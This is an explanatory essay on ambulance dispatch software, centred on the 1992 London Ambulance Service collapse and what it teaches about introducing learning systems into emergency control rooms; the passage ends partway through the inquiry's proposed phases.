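# Lessons from computerized ambulance dispatch for deploying learning systems in emergency response

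## How an emergency call becomes an ambulance

In ambulance dispatch, an ambulance service takes calls for medical help, judges how urgent each one is, and responds with a vehicle, advice or a referral. Most of this work happens in a control room, where staff use computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software that records calls, tracks ambulances, and proposes or makes assignments. England's 11 ambulance services provide more than 9 million episodes of care a year, according to NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026).

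London's ambulance service first considered computerized dispatch in the early 1980s, according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), so control rooms have had decades to learn what it does well and badly. They are now adding learning systems, which is software whose decision rules are fitted to past data rather than written by hand. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of US emergency call centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, though that figure includes centers that were only considering a product. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyze medical calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). These tools use the same callers' words and vehicle positions as the older software, and they serve the same staff.

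### One call, step by step

Suppose a woman in England dials 999, the emergency number, because her father has chest pain. The official timing of the call starts when the telephone company BT tries to connect her to an ambulance control room. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the rulebook for counting and timing calls, labels this moment T0. The call-taker, who will question her, answers at T1, which should be ten seconds after T0 on average. She may not reach her local control room, because a national routing platform automatically diverts some calls to a service elsewhere in the country. In the United States, the call-taker may work for a different organization from the one that sends the ambulance. NEMSIS, the national data standard for ambulance records, has an optional field for the time when a separate call-taker notifies dispatch.

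The call-taker next establishes the address. In the early 1990s, a London call-taker found it in a map book and copied the coordinates onto a form. CAD now checks the address the caller gives against a computerized list of places, and many mobile phones transmit their position. According to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, a study of Copenhagen's service, call-takers there still ask for the address. They have good reason to ask, because the caller's phone is not always where the patient is.

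Every English ambulance service must start with a few screening questions, meant to catch an immediate threat to life before the full interview. The call-taker then follows a script. In London, Drake, Pollitt and colleagues (2018, *Data for Ambulance Dispatch*) observed call-takers using software that displayed a tree of question cards and recorded the answers. The call-takers also reassured callers and used common sense to classify what they heard. Some services have clinicians take the calls instead, as in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, where nurses answer and a rule-based program structures their interviews.

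The answers lead to a code, and the code to a priority. This sorting of patients by how urgently they need help is triage. England has four main categories:

- Category 1, life-threatening: a vehicle should arrive within 7 minutes on average, and within 15 minutes for nine patients in ten.
- Category 2, emergency: 18 minutes on average, 40 for nine in ten.
- Category 3, urgent: 120 minutes for nine in ten.
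- Category 4, less urgent: 180 minutes for nine in ten.

The response clock can start before the call-taker reaches a code. In Category 1, it starts when the call-taker reaches a code, when a dispatcher assigns the first vehicle, or 30 seconds after T0, whichever comes first. In the other categories, the 30 seconds becomes 240. If the call-taker takes six minutes to code the father's chest pain and nobody has assigned a vehicle, the last two minutes count as response time.

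A priority can change after the caller hangs up. For some Category 2 conditions, English services delay dispatch for up to 5 minutes while a clinician reviews the case. The clinician may queue it for a telephone assessment, which holds it for another 10 minutes. When that time runs out, the case normally returns automatically to its old place in the dispatch queue. Under extreme pressure, a service may extend the two periods to 10 and 30 minutes. Staff can re-triage the patient until a vehicle arrives.

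The dispatcher then chooses a vehicle, though in some services the same person also takes the call. CAD shows a map of each ambulance's satellite position and status next to the list of waiting patients. Sending the nearest free ambulance is sometimes a mistake, because it may leave a district without cover just before the next call. London had a separate desk to watch for such gaps. The Swedish centers typically keep one ambulance in reserve for the next top-priority patient. A dispatcher can also divert an ambulance that is already on its way to a patient, and NHS England requires services to be able to do this quickly when a sicker patient calls. Drake and colleagues stress how much of this is guesswork, because nobody in the room knows for certain how long a journey will take, where the next call will come from, or how long a hospital will keep a crew waiting.

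To alert the crew, CAD sends the address, priority, main complaint and basic patient details to a terminal in the vehicle. The crew and dispatcher can talk over the radio if they need to.

From here the crew presses buttons on the terminal to log that they are responding, on scene, taking the patient to hospital, or available again. Vehicle tracking can also log the arrival when the ambulance comes within 200 meters of the patient. At the hospital, another interval starts when the ambulance stops in the unloading bay, or in the queue for it, and ends when the patient is on hospital equipment and the crew can leave. American services record a similar sequence, which NASEMSO's *EMS Time Interval Definitions* (2024) lists from the emergency call to "Unit Back in Service".

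That last status also affects the next caller. If the crew forgets to press the button, CAD shows a free ambulance as busy and the dispatcher passes over it. Someone who knows the crew may notice the error, but software that assigns vehicles by itself relies only on the button press. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry judged that London's automatic design needed almost perfectly accurate data to work.

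### Recording, recommending and deciding

In the paper system that London's dispatch software replaced, the call-taker wrote the details on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms, looked for duplicates and sorted them among three divisions of the city. An allocator picked an ambulance, using notes of what crews had reported by radio, and a third person telephoned the ambulance station or passed the form to a radio operator. The standard allowed three minutes for the whole process. The inquiry thought computer-aided dispatch could bring simple cases under one minute.

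CAD can take over this work to three degrees. Software that *records* stores the call and shows it to whoever needs it, as the form and conveyor belt did. Software that *recommends* proposes a priority or a vehicle, which a person accepts or rejects. Software that *decides* makes a choice that takes effect without anybody approving it. Other British services had automated gradually. They computerized call-taking first, in some cases then added maps of vehicle positions, and were only starting to consider software that recommends when London planned to go from paper to full automation in one phase. That attempt collapsed in October 1992.

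Dispatch software that is meant only to recommend can end up deciding in practice. A dispatcher with ten patients waiting and four seconds to review each proposal will accept nearly all of them, even if the manual describes the software as advisory. To keep control of the decision, staff need the time, information and authority to refuse.

Dispatch software can follow rules that people wrote or rules learned from data. The English 15-minute hold is a fixed rule that people wrote, so anyone can read it and work out what will happen to a given case. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish model fitted to past calls to estimate which of several waiting patients is at greatest risk. The model takes 2,367 inputs, most of them words and two-word phrases from staff notes or particular answers to scripted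 questions, and the fitting process, not a person, sets the weight of each one. Both kinds of software run in the same Swedish control rooms. The nurses' rule-based program sets the priority, and the model compares patients whom the nurses have already put in the lower-priority group.

Fixed rules and learning systems can each record information, recommend an action, or act on their own. The English routing platform and the hold timer follow fixed rules and act without human approval. The counting rules also provide for "auto-dispatch", the automatic assignment of a vehicle. The Swedish model, a learning system, only recommends. A learning system that transcribes a call only records, though a wrong transcript can still mislead whoever reads it.

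Fixed rules currently handle most of the routine work, such as ordering the questions, turning answers into codes, and returning held cases to the queue. Learning systems have so far been introduced mostly at the start and end of the interview. Some US centers use AI to handle non-emergency calls (Iowa Public Radio, *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers*, 2026), and one regional center is introducing it in phases (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). The 740 emergency communications professionals in Carey's survey wanted AI to be used first for routine tasks such as handling these calls, along with transcription and translation.

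Researchers have mostly studied tasks other than the ones the surveyed professionals would start with. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven were about recognizing or classifying a patient's condition, most often cardiac arrest. Five were about operations, namely which patient to put first, which route to drive, and how long an ambulance would take compared with a drone carrying a defibrillator. The other two used simulated calls. Only two of the 18 were randomized trials, one of cardiac arrest alerts and one of ranking waiting patients, so neither tested a task the professionals would start with.

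### Two errors and three measures

Over-triage means giving a patient a higher priority than the condition warrants, and under-triage means giving a lower one. Call-takers cannot examine patients, and many callers give answers that would fit either a patient who is truly ill or one who is not. A service has to decide which of these calls to treat as urgent. Treating more of them as urgent catches more of the truly ill but also sends more ambulances to people who do not need one.

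A service could err heavily toward over-triage and accept the waste if it had ambulances to spare, but they run short often enough that Spangler and colleagues built their trial around moments when two or more patients are waiting for the next free vehicle. If that ambulance goes to a patient who could have waited, it is unavailable to one who could not, so over-triaging the first patient does the same harm as under-triaging the second.

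Better information can reduce both over-triage and under-triage, which is the argument for video calls and for having a clinician phone back, but both measures require staff and take minutes. A more accurate model may still reduce one error while increasing the other. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which a model assigned the right priority 60.8% of the time, compared with 47.6% for call-center specialists. The model cut over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1%, but under-triage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. Per 1,000 patients, that is 146 fewer over-triaged and 14 more under-triaged. Whether this is an improvement depends on how sick those 14 were and who got the ambulances that the 146 no longer took.

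Three measures describe how well a person or tool detects a condition. The table shows the results of an alert tool on 1,000 invented calls, 20 of them true emergencies.

| | True emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool detects, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Even though the tool is right about 95% of non-cases, it raises nearly three false alerts for every true one because non-cases far outnumber true cases.

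If the tool is made more sensitive, so that it finds 19 of the 20 patients, and specificity drops to 90% as a result, false alerts double to 98 and positive predictive value falls to 16%. The tool then finds one more patient but raises 49 more false alerts. Accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool in the table scores 94.9%, while a tool that never raised an alert would score 98% without finding any of the patients.

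Real figures can be more lopsided. In the trial of cardiac arrest alerts that Lee and colleagues review, the software had a specificity of 97.4% but a positive predictive value of only 17.8%.

### Why mistakes are hard to see

A control room learns quickly whether an ambulance arrived on time, but it is much harder to establish whether it went to the right patient, partly because the evidence comes later and from elsewhere. Spangler and colleagues judged each Swedish dispatch decision partly by the patient's National Early Warning Score, which measures how ill someone is from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The crew normally took those signs on arrival, after the dispatcher had chosen. Other outcomes, hospital admission within 72 hours and death within 30 days, took longer to learn and came from outside the control room. The researchers had to leave one of their two sites out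 of part of the analysis because they could not gather all its hospital data. Even the time of handover at the hospital goes unrecorded often enough that NHS England counts the handovers for which neither side logged a time.

Official statistics can also hide under-triage. Suppose the call-taker puts the father with chest pain in Category 3, and his daughter rings again after 50 minutes because he is worse. If the second call puts him in Category 1, English rules start the response clock from that call, so an ambulance that arrives six minutes later meets the standard. The rule is reasonable when a patient has deteriorated, but the recorded response time is the same if the first call-taker chose too low a category. Only an audit that links the two calls could show which happened.

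Records also can't show what would have happened if the dispatcher had decided differently. If the father dies after a long wait, no record can show whether he would have lived had the ambulance come at once. If it does come at once and he reaches hospital in good shape, he may look like a case of over-triage even if prompt treatment kept him well. Randomized trials get around this problem for groups, by comparing patients randomly assigned to different methods, but not for any single patient.

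The same gap affects the data used to build learning systems. The Swedish team trained its model to predict four outcomes. Two of them, transport with lights and sirens and treatment by the crew, were decisions by ambulance staff, so the model's risk score reflects what crews tend to do as well as how ill the patient is.

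## How London's automatic allocation collapsed in October 1992

The London Ambulance Service switched to automatic allocation on Monday 26 October 1992 and gave it up the next afternoon. *Ambulance chief quits after patients die in computer failure* (Mackinnon and Goodwin, 1992) reports that during that time callers listened to a ringing tone for minutes on end, some patients got two ambulances and others none, and ambulances arrived up to three hours late. Yet the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry concluded that the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense" on either day. It kept running, and overall it did what its designers had intended. Dispatch broke down because small errors in the system's records led to bad assignments, which led to more errors, and the staff who used to catch them no longer could.

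### Choosing the nearest ambulance

London's ambulance service covered just over 600 square miles and 6.8 million residents. It had 305 emergency ambulances and took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. Managers wanted software to propose a vehicle for most of those calls, leaving only the most complex to a dispatcher (called an "allocator" in London). *Failure Of A Computer System*, Cunio's account of a 1994 seminar by Paul Williams, one of the inquiry's three members, puts the intended automatic share at 90%.

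To propose an ambulance, the software needed each vehicle's location and availability. Equipment in the vehicle calculated its position from radio signals, in theory to within 50 meters every 13 seconds. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons, which took each job through a cycle of amber, red and green. The software then calculated travel times and proposed the nearest ambulance with the right status. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance without involving a dispatcher.

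"Nearest" meant nearest according to the record, which was often wrong during partial trials earlier in 1992. Messages were lost in radio blackspots, and the channels were overloaded at shift changes, when many crews logged on at once. A mistake in a formula made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody corrected it until October. Some crews forgot to press a button because they were busy with a patient, and others gave up after a message repeatedly failed to send. If a crew took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned, someone had to correct the record by hand.

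Even a mostly accurate record may not be good enough. If the entry for each ambulance is right 95% of the time, and errors in different entries are independent, the entries for the ten ambulances closest to a patient will all be right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Many of the errors will be harmless, because they concern an ambulance the software would not have chosen anyway.

The design gave staff little opportunity to correct the errors that mattered. The inquiry observed that regularly second-guessing the system's proposals would have impaired its performance, and that staff would trust the proposals only if the system worked perfectly all the time, which it had never done.

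### What changed on 26 October

In the months before the switch, London had used the same software semi-manually. Call-takers entered the details of each call on a computer, which were then printed on paper. Each of the city's three divisions had a dispatcher who sat with a radio operator and a colleague who passed on the orders. Dispatchers kept notes on each vehicle in what they called an activation box. They could use the notes, the printouts and the radio to update a vehicle's status themselves and override a poor proposal from the software.

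On 26 October managers moved to the full design, and the working arrangements changed together:

- Staff lost the paper copies and the activation boxes that had served as a backup.
- Managers rearranged the control room, so people worked in unfamiliar positions, away from colleagues with whom they had solved problems before.
- Dispatchers no longer sat with the radio operators, or with the staff who dealt with the software's error messages.
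- A single London-wide pool of ambulances replaced the three divisions.
- Staff could assign only the ambulances that the software proposed.
- Some call-takers began sending ambulances themselves under the 11-minute rule, while separate dispatchers handled emergency calls, doctors' urgent requests and routine patient transport.

Each of these changes had a reason. With a London-wide pool, dispatchers can send the closest ambulance even if it is in another division, and letting the call-taker send it saves a step. But together the changes removed most of the ways a person could notice that the record was wrong. A dispatcher sitting next to a radio operator might overhear a crew saying it was free. A dispatcher who covered a single division could keep rough track of its ambulances from memory, which is much harder for all of London. Even when dispatchers did spot an error, the rule about proposals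 left them little room to act on it.

The software was the same before and during the collapse, apart from changes that the inquiry judged irrelevant, so the episode is a crude comparison of two ways of working with one program. The semi-manual method had mixed success before 26 October. After London went back to it on the afternoon of 27 October, it worked reasonably well until an unrelated programming error crashed the system on 4 November. The comparison is imperfect because London also put more call-takers on each shift after the collapse, which shortened the wait for an answer. Even so, it is good evidence that the new arrangements, more than any new fault in the code, made a flawed system unworkable.

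### How the errors fed one another

According to the inquiry, the full system went live at 7 a.m. on Monday, when demand was light and staff could cope with the system's mistakes. (Mackinnon and Goodwin gave the time as 3 a.m.) The morning rush brought more incidents, and every incident brought more status reports and location fixes that could go wrong.

Suppose a crew's message that it is free gets lost in a radio blackspot, and a patient around the corner then calls for help. The software proposes an ambulance several miles away, which spends longer on the road and leaves its own district short. When a second patient calls from that district, there are fewer ambulances nearby to choose from, while the first crew is still idle. According to Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates, one MP described a 92-year-old woman who waited seven hours although crews were available a few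 miles away.

Crews got frustrated with these assignments and with the public's reaction when they arrived late. The inquiry thought this frustration may have made some of them report their status less reliably, which would have added more errors to the record.

The software also returned incidents to the list of those awaiting attention if it had not received the full sequence of status reports, even when crews had already dealt with them. The list therefore mixed patients who had no ambulance with patients whom a crew had already reached. At one stage the two-line summaries scrolled onto the screen so fast that dispatchers lost time trying to stop them from disappearing.

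A second list, of *exception messages*, filled up alongside it. The software raised one when something did not match its record, such as a crew responding in the wrong vehicle, and staff had to resolve each one. It did not sort these messages by urgency. Unresolved messages generated further messages, and the system slowed as the queue grew. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff could easily miss them. The inquiry thought staff would have been less likely to overlook them on paper.

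Finding an ambulance took longer as well. The software needed much more processing power to work out travel times for distant vehicles, so it was slowest when few ambulances were available. Dispatchers then spent time confirming that the proposed vehicle was available, and the software stopped anyone else from assigning it while they checked. One dispatcher reportedly assigned ambulances without sending them, which would have made them unavailable while their patients waited.

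Two measures failed to relieve the pressure. Voice traffic had been crowding the radio channels and blocking data messages, so on 26 October staff were told to keep it to a minimum. More data messages got through, but crews and dispatchers had also used voice contact to catch wrong or duplicate assignments, and the inquiry judged that losing it canceled out the benefit. At one point staff also cleared the exception queue to speed up the computers. This probably left more patients without an ambulance, presumably because some of the deleted messages were the only sign that nobody had reached them.

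People whose ambulance had not come rang again to ask where it was. The control room already had too few call-takers, and these repeat calls took up part of their time while new emergencies waited. The average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October. Mackinnon and Goodwin reported that some callers queued for up to 30 minutes. The software also missed some duplicates, so a second call about the same patient could become a second incident and take a second ambulance.

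### Why the extra calls were mostly a symptom

The government first blamed the collapse on heavy demand. On 28 October the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that exceptional circumstances had arisen, including a dramatic increase in calls. The following February she withdrew this explanation, saying it was "not strictly accurate" to suggest that an excessive number of calls had caused the difficulties (Hansard, 1993).

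The inquiry found that on both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October. After adjusting for the unusual share of repeat calls, it found that the number of telephone calls was only 6% above average. Even the unadjusted total fell within the range the service could expect on 95 days out of 100.

The count of patients is weaker evidence than it looks, because a service that cannot reach people will carry fewer of them. One MP described a woman who had a heart attack, waited 45 minutes for an ambulance, and died after her husband drove her to hospital. The adjusted call count doesn't have this problem, and it rose by 6%, which is small for a service whose demand varies from day to day.

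The control room had created much of the extra work itself, on two fairly ordinary days, and the same arrangements could have produced the same result on any other day. This matters for what a service does next, because more spare capacity and some reassurance that such days are rare would have been the answer if a freak surge had overwhelmed London.

### A tipping point

A simple illustrative model shows how a control room can cope for hours and then lose control without any further rise in demand. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

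Let *E* be the number of exception messages waiting. New ones arrive at a steady rate *a* per hour. Each waiting message also breeds others at a rate *g* per hour, because an uncorrected error leads to more errors. Staff clear *c* messages an hour. The backlog therefore changes each hour by

*a* + *gE* − *c*

The backlog holds steady when this equals zero, at *E* = (*c* − *a*)/*g*, which is 80 messages when *a* = 12, *c* = 20 and *g* = 0.1. Staff can reduce a backlog smaller than 80, but a larger one keeps growing.

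| Messages waiting at the start | Arriving per hour | Cleared per hour | Initial change per hour | Waiting after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 20 | −4 | 0 |
| 60 | 18 | 20 | −2 | about 36 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 22 | 20 | +2 | about 125 |
| 120 | 24 | 20 | +4 | about 169 |

Suppose 20 messages are waiting when a radio fault suddenly adds 50 more. The backlog of 70 will clear without special measures. If the fault adds 70 instead, the backlog of 90 will keep growing even after someone repairs the radio. Staff would be doing the same work at the same speed in both cases, and the two situations would have looked similar until the fault.

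Slow computers, like those in London, can also lower the threshold. If slower screens cut the clearing rate from 20 to 16 an hour, the threshold falls from 80 to 40. A backlog of 60, which staff had been reducing, then starts to grow, even though nothing new has gone wrong outside the control room. If the clearing rate falls to 12, staff can only just keep up with the steady arrivals, and any backlog will grow.

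With these invented numbers, the excess over 80 grows slowly, doubling about every seven hours. Crews and control room staff in London saw trouble within hours of the start, which would fit a higher breeding rate. Setting *g* at 0.5 lowers the threshold to 16 messages and the doubling time to about 1.4 hours. In the model, deleting messages immediately brings *E* back below the threshold, which may explain why clearing the exception queue was tempting. But the model counts messages only as workload and leaves out that some of the real ones concerned patients.

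More detailed models behave similarly. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, simulated an organization facing routine interruptions, each of which its staff know how to handle. Unresolved interruptions create stress. A little stress makes people work faster, but a lot makes them slower and more prone to error. The simulated organization recovered when the rate of interruptions doubled for one minute, but collapsed when the rate rose by 120% for one minute. Smaller shocks were enough to cause a collapse when the normal workload was closer to capacity.

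Rudolph and Repenning's result depends on the assumption that heavy stress reduces performance, and psychologists have disputed how widely that is true. The argument for a tipping point in London does not depend on this assumption, because the screens and the proposal software both slowed as the workload grew.

The repeat calls formed their own feedback loop, of a kind that also occurs in software. A program that gets no reply from a server usually sends its request again, much as a worried relative calls again. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Each request times out after 9 seconds, and the sender retries up to three times. In one simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the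 queue still had not emptied. Without the retries it would have drained, because the server could handle more than it was receiving. Cutting the incoming load to 8 requests a second let the server recover quickly.

An ambulance service can't refuse a sixth of its emergency calls, though it can pass some to another service, as England's routing platform now does. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different remedy. In its example, a server can process 35 requests in each time step and normally receives 30, but after a surge it stays overloaded because it uses its capacity on repeats of requests it has already served. If it processes original requests before repeats, it can recover without refusing any requests.

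A control room can copy this only in part. Call-takers can't tell that a call is a repeat until they answer it, and the caller may have rung back because the patient is getting worse. Staff or software can then quickly match the call to the existing incident, so that it takes a minute of a call-taker's time but doesn't tie up an extra ambulance.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to components that each respond sensibly to a shock but disturb the others in doing so. London's control room fits that description. It was reasonable for a relative to ring again, for a dispatcher to hold a vehicle while checking that it was free, and for staff to clear a queue that was slowing the computers, but these actions made the delays worse.

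### The dispute over deaths

Within two days of the collapse, newspapers were reporting that it had killed people, based on claims from Nupe, the public employees' union that represented ambulance staff. Its divisional officer, Chris Humphreys, said the number of deaths was hard to verify but could be as high as 20. The next day Watts and Mackinnon (1992), in *Software failure 'may be behind ambulance crisis'*, wrote that the failure "was said to have cost between 10 and 20 lives" and that some delays had reached 11 hours. The Independent's leading article, *A matter of life and death*, admitted that nobody knew whether the number was two or 20.

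Later accounts repeated the figure despite the doubts about it. Cunio wrote of at least 20 deaths "associated with, although not proven to be caused by" the failure. Anderson (1998), in *Safety failure*, wrote that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives", without saying who believed it or why. None of these accounts lists the deaths or explains how they were counted, and the number seems to come from the union's estimate.

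The inquiry disagreed, saying that only a coroner's court could determine whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and the inquiry had been advised that no coroner had blamed the service. It asked the media outlets that had reported deaths to make this clear. In Parliament, Bottomley called the claims irresponsible scaremongering.

The coroners' findings don't rule out deaths caused by the delays. The 26 cases covered about fifteen months, most of them before the switch, and two more were outstanding when the inquiry reported, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. The inquiry also began by saying that no coroner had blamed the service for a death, but ended by saying that none had found that a late ambulance caused one. These claims differ, because a coroner could think that a delay had contributed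 to a death without blaming the service. And as with the father in the earlier example, a coroner looking at a single case often cannot know whether a prompt ambulance would have saved the patient.

Even the facts of individual cases were disputed. Press reports said that a 14-year-old boy had died of an asthma attack after waiting 45 minutes. The ambulance service replied that it had dealt with the call in 28 minutes, which was still twice the 14-minute target. The MP Richard Ottaway told Parliament that three of his constituents had died after unacceptable waits, and that the wife of one had waited eight minutes for someone to answer her call.

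In the year to March 1992, 64% of London's emergency calls got an ambulance within 14 minutes, according to a written answer in Hansard (1992). Cunio put the figure during the collapse at under 20%. If both numbers are about right, roughly a thousand more patients than usual waited longer than 14 minutes. Cunio's figure is second-hand, and many of those patients would not have been in danger. But with that many extra delays, some lasting hours, it is quite plausible that somebody died who would otherwise have lived.

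To estimate how many deaths the collapse caused, someone would have had to follow up the patients from those two days and compare their deaths with those of similar patients on ordinary days. The government promised that the service's acting chief executive would investigate every alleged death, but the inquiry's discussion of the deaths cites only the coroners. There is therefore no good evidence that 20 people died because of the collapse, or that nobody did.

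### What would carry over to a learning system

Several causes of the collapse were specific to 1992. Voice and data shared too few radio channels. The location equipment was less reliable near tall buildings and power cables, where satellite positioning and mobile networks now work better, though not perfectly. Some screens took several seconds to fill because the developers had used a new tool meant for building small programs quickly. A modern computer can calculate travel times for a whole fleet almost instantly. Urgent messages scrolled off the top of the screen, which a different design could have prevented. Relations between managers and staff were also unusually bad after a damaging national pay dispute.

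A learning system that assigns ambulances also needs data on where they are and which are free, and it gets this from crews and vehicle tracking, as London's software did. But it could learn from past data when a recorded status is likely to be wrong. For example, if an ambulance that has been at a hospital for an hour is usually free, whatever its recorded status, the system could flag that status for someone to check. Fixed rules could do this too, but a person would have to think of each pattern first. However, the learned patterns come from normal days. If a radio network fails or hospitals suddenly start holding crews for hours, an inference that was usually right can be wrong for many ambulances at the same time.

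Repeat calls also depend on how long people wait, so longer waits would fill the telephone lines whether a rule, a learned model or a person with a map assigned the ambulances.

Better predictions could make a control room more fragile if managers use them to justify cutting staff. In the illustrative model, suppose a learning system halves the errors, so that new messages arrive at 6 an hour instead of 12. The service then halves the number of people who deal with them, and they clear 10 an hour instead of 20. A normal day looks fine because the ratio of work to staff is unchanged. But the safety margin depends on the difference between the clearing rate and the arrival rate, which has also halved. The threshold for a runaway therefore falls from 80 messages to 40, so a smaller disturbance can start one.

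The inquiry thought the principles of the London system were sound and that something like it could work in the future. But it wanted three parts left until last: call-takers sending ambulances themselves, the London-wide pool, and fully automatic management of the fleet. It judged that the risk of inappropriate assignments probably outweighed the time saved by letting call-takers send vehicles. It thought automation should assist control room staff rather than replace them until the software was more capable and its location and status data were almost 100% accurate. A learned model may make the software more capable, but it does not by itself make those data accurate.

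A monitor that checked only whether London's software was running would have missed the failure, because the software kept producing proposals throughout. Such a monitor would also miss the failure of a learning system that kept ranking ambulances from a record full of errors. The warning signs on 26 October were the growing exception queue, the number of ambulances that were not where the screen showed them, and the time it took to answer the telephone. Tom Anderson, a software reliability specialist whom Watts and Mackinnon interviewed that week, said that an overloaded system should go into a fallback mode.

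## Switching a control room to new software

On one morning in October 1992, the London Ambulance Service's managers gave the software a new role, rearranged the control room and took away the paper. They could have spread these changes over months in several ways. All of them carry some risk, because a control room can't close during the switch, and staff have to handle real emergencies on software they don't yet know well.

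### Ways of going live

In a *one-step replacement*, the old method stops and the new one starts at a set hour. Staff have only one way of working to remember and one record of where the ambulances are, but problems arrive together. Suppose a service makes eight changes, each with an independent 10% chance of causing serious trouble. The chance that at least one causes serious trouble is 57%, whatever the schedule. If the service makes all eight on the same morning, there is a 19% chance that staff will face two or more serious problems at once, with no easy way to tell which change caused which. If it makes the changes one at a time, staff face each problem while the rest of the room still works as before.

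A service can also use *part of the new system beside the old method*. The weak points are then where the two meet. In January 1992, London began using a semi-manual method that depended on printers that were not in the original design. One day somebody had turned a printer off, so the details of a call stayed in its memory and the service did not send an ambulance.

When London went back to dispatching from printouts, which was safer than the paperless system, it had no working backup server. The main server crashed on 4 November 1992. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle, and after three weeks there was none left. A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up only for the paperless system, and nobody had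 tested what would happen if the main server failed while staff worked from printouts.

Full *parallel running*, in which both systems process every case and staff compare the results, suits a payroll better than a control room. Only one system can send the ambulance. If the new system would have sent a different crew, its record stays wrong until someone enters what happened. Staff would have to type everything twice, or engineers would have to link the systems, and the link could fail too. Parallel running is easier for a model that only gives advice, because researchers can hide its output from staff.

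The remaining approach is to introduce the system *by function or by area*, for example call-taking before vehicle tracking, or one district before the next. The service then has to keep two sets of procedures for longer, and ambulances switch methods when they cross a district boundary. Small trials can also mislead. London first tried vehicle tracking together with status buttons in its North East division, where managers thought the crews were most supportive, so the trial was weak evidence of how reluctant crews would use them. A radio network that can handle one division may also fail when the whole city uses it.

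### How the 1992 project reached its switch

London had already abandoned one dispatch project, budgeted at about £7.5 million, in the autumn of 1990 after tests showed the system could not handle the expected load. New managers, under pressure to improve very poor response times, saw a second system as the main way to do it. They advertised for suppliers in February 1991 and wanted the full system running by 8 January 1992.

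The consultants Arthur Andersen had advised the chief executive to allow 19 months and £1.5 million if London could buy a ready-made package, and significantly more of both if it couldn't. London chose custom software but gave the project 11 months and about £1.5 million. The director in charge of the project never saw Arthur Andersen's report.

Thirty-five companies expressed interest, and most of the suppliers who met the project team questioned the timetable. The team told them it was not negotiable. Some offered a basic system by the deadline and the rest in 1993, which was close to what the inquiry later recommended. But no proposal that missed the deadline for the full system reached the shortlist.

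The purchasing rules required London to accept the lowest bid unless it had "good and sufficient reasons to the contrary". The winning group of companies bid £937,463, about £700,000 less than its nearest rival, including only £35,000 for developing the dispatch software. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had asked why the bid was so low. Systems Options, the small firm that would write the software, had built administrative systems for emergency services but never a dispatch system. One of its customers, Staffordshire's fire service, warned that the firm's resources were stretched. One of the fire service's letters reached London's project team four days before the board approved the purchase, but board members said nobody had told them about it.

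More warnings followed the board's decision. In June 1991 the project group noted that similar projects usually took about eighteen months, while this one had six, and that the supplier's plan left no time for revisions. In November an internal reviewer found many problems but advised keeping the date, to maintain pressure on the suppliers. In March 1992 the same reviewer reported that the radio interface software was failing almost daily and said it was essential to test the communications under load. The inquiry found no sign that the project's managers acted on this report, and the board never received it. A consultancy offered to check the software's quality, but the project team wanted to avoid the cost and did not reply.

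The regional health authority, which oversaw the ambulance service and later commissioned the inquiry, didn't step in either. Its general manager repeatedly raised concerns during 1992, and each time the authority accepted the chief executive's assurance that all would be well. Nobody commissioned a full independent review.

Staff had done most of their training for a January launch. By October they had forgotten much of it, and the programmers had kept changing the software. Control room staff and ambulance crews had also trained separately, although the system depended on each group understanding what the other needed from it.

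By 26 October, staff had logged 1,513 problems with the system, and 81 were still open. On London's four-point scale, 35 were minor and 44 would mean a poorer service to patients. The other two were in the second most serious category, for faults that had to be fixed before the system could work in live operation. One affected how the screen displayed multiple incident reports. The other made the software misread status messages from vehicles, which could corrupt the record it used to choose ambulances. The log may also have been incomplete, because the supplier sometimes bypassed it when changing the software at a user's request.

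London made the switch partly in stages. After missing its January deadline, it spent the next nine months bringing in the system piece by piece, first call-taking and then vehicle tracking and status buttons. Managers could see from these trials that the vehicle record was unreliable, but they went ahead. The inquiry objected that nobody had required each phase to be shown to work before the next began. The software also kept changing, so there was never a stable version to test as a whole.

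### The inquiry's plan and the 1996 replacement

The inquiry thought a complete system would take up to four years. It proposed three phases:

1. **Call-taking.** Staff would enter calls on a computer, find the address in its list of places and print the details for dispatchers. London would need better printers and a check that staff acted on every printout. It would leave out the software for prioritizing patients and retrain its control room staff. If the existing software passed its quality tests, this phase could start within two or three months.
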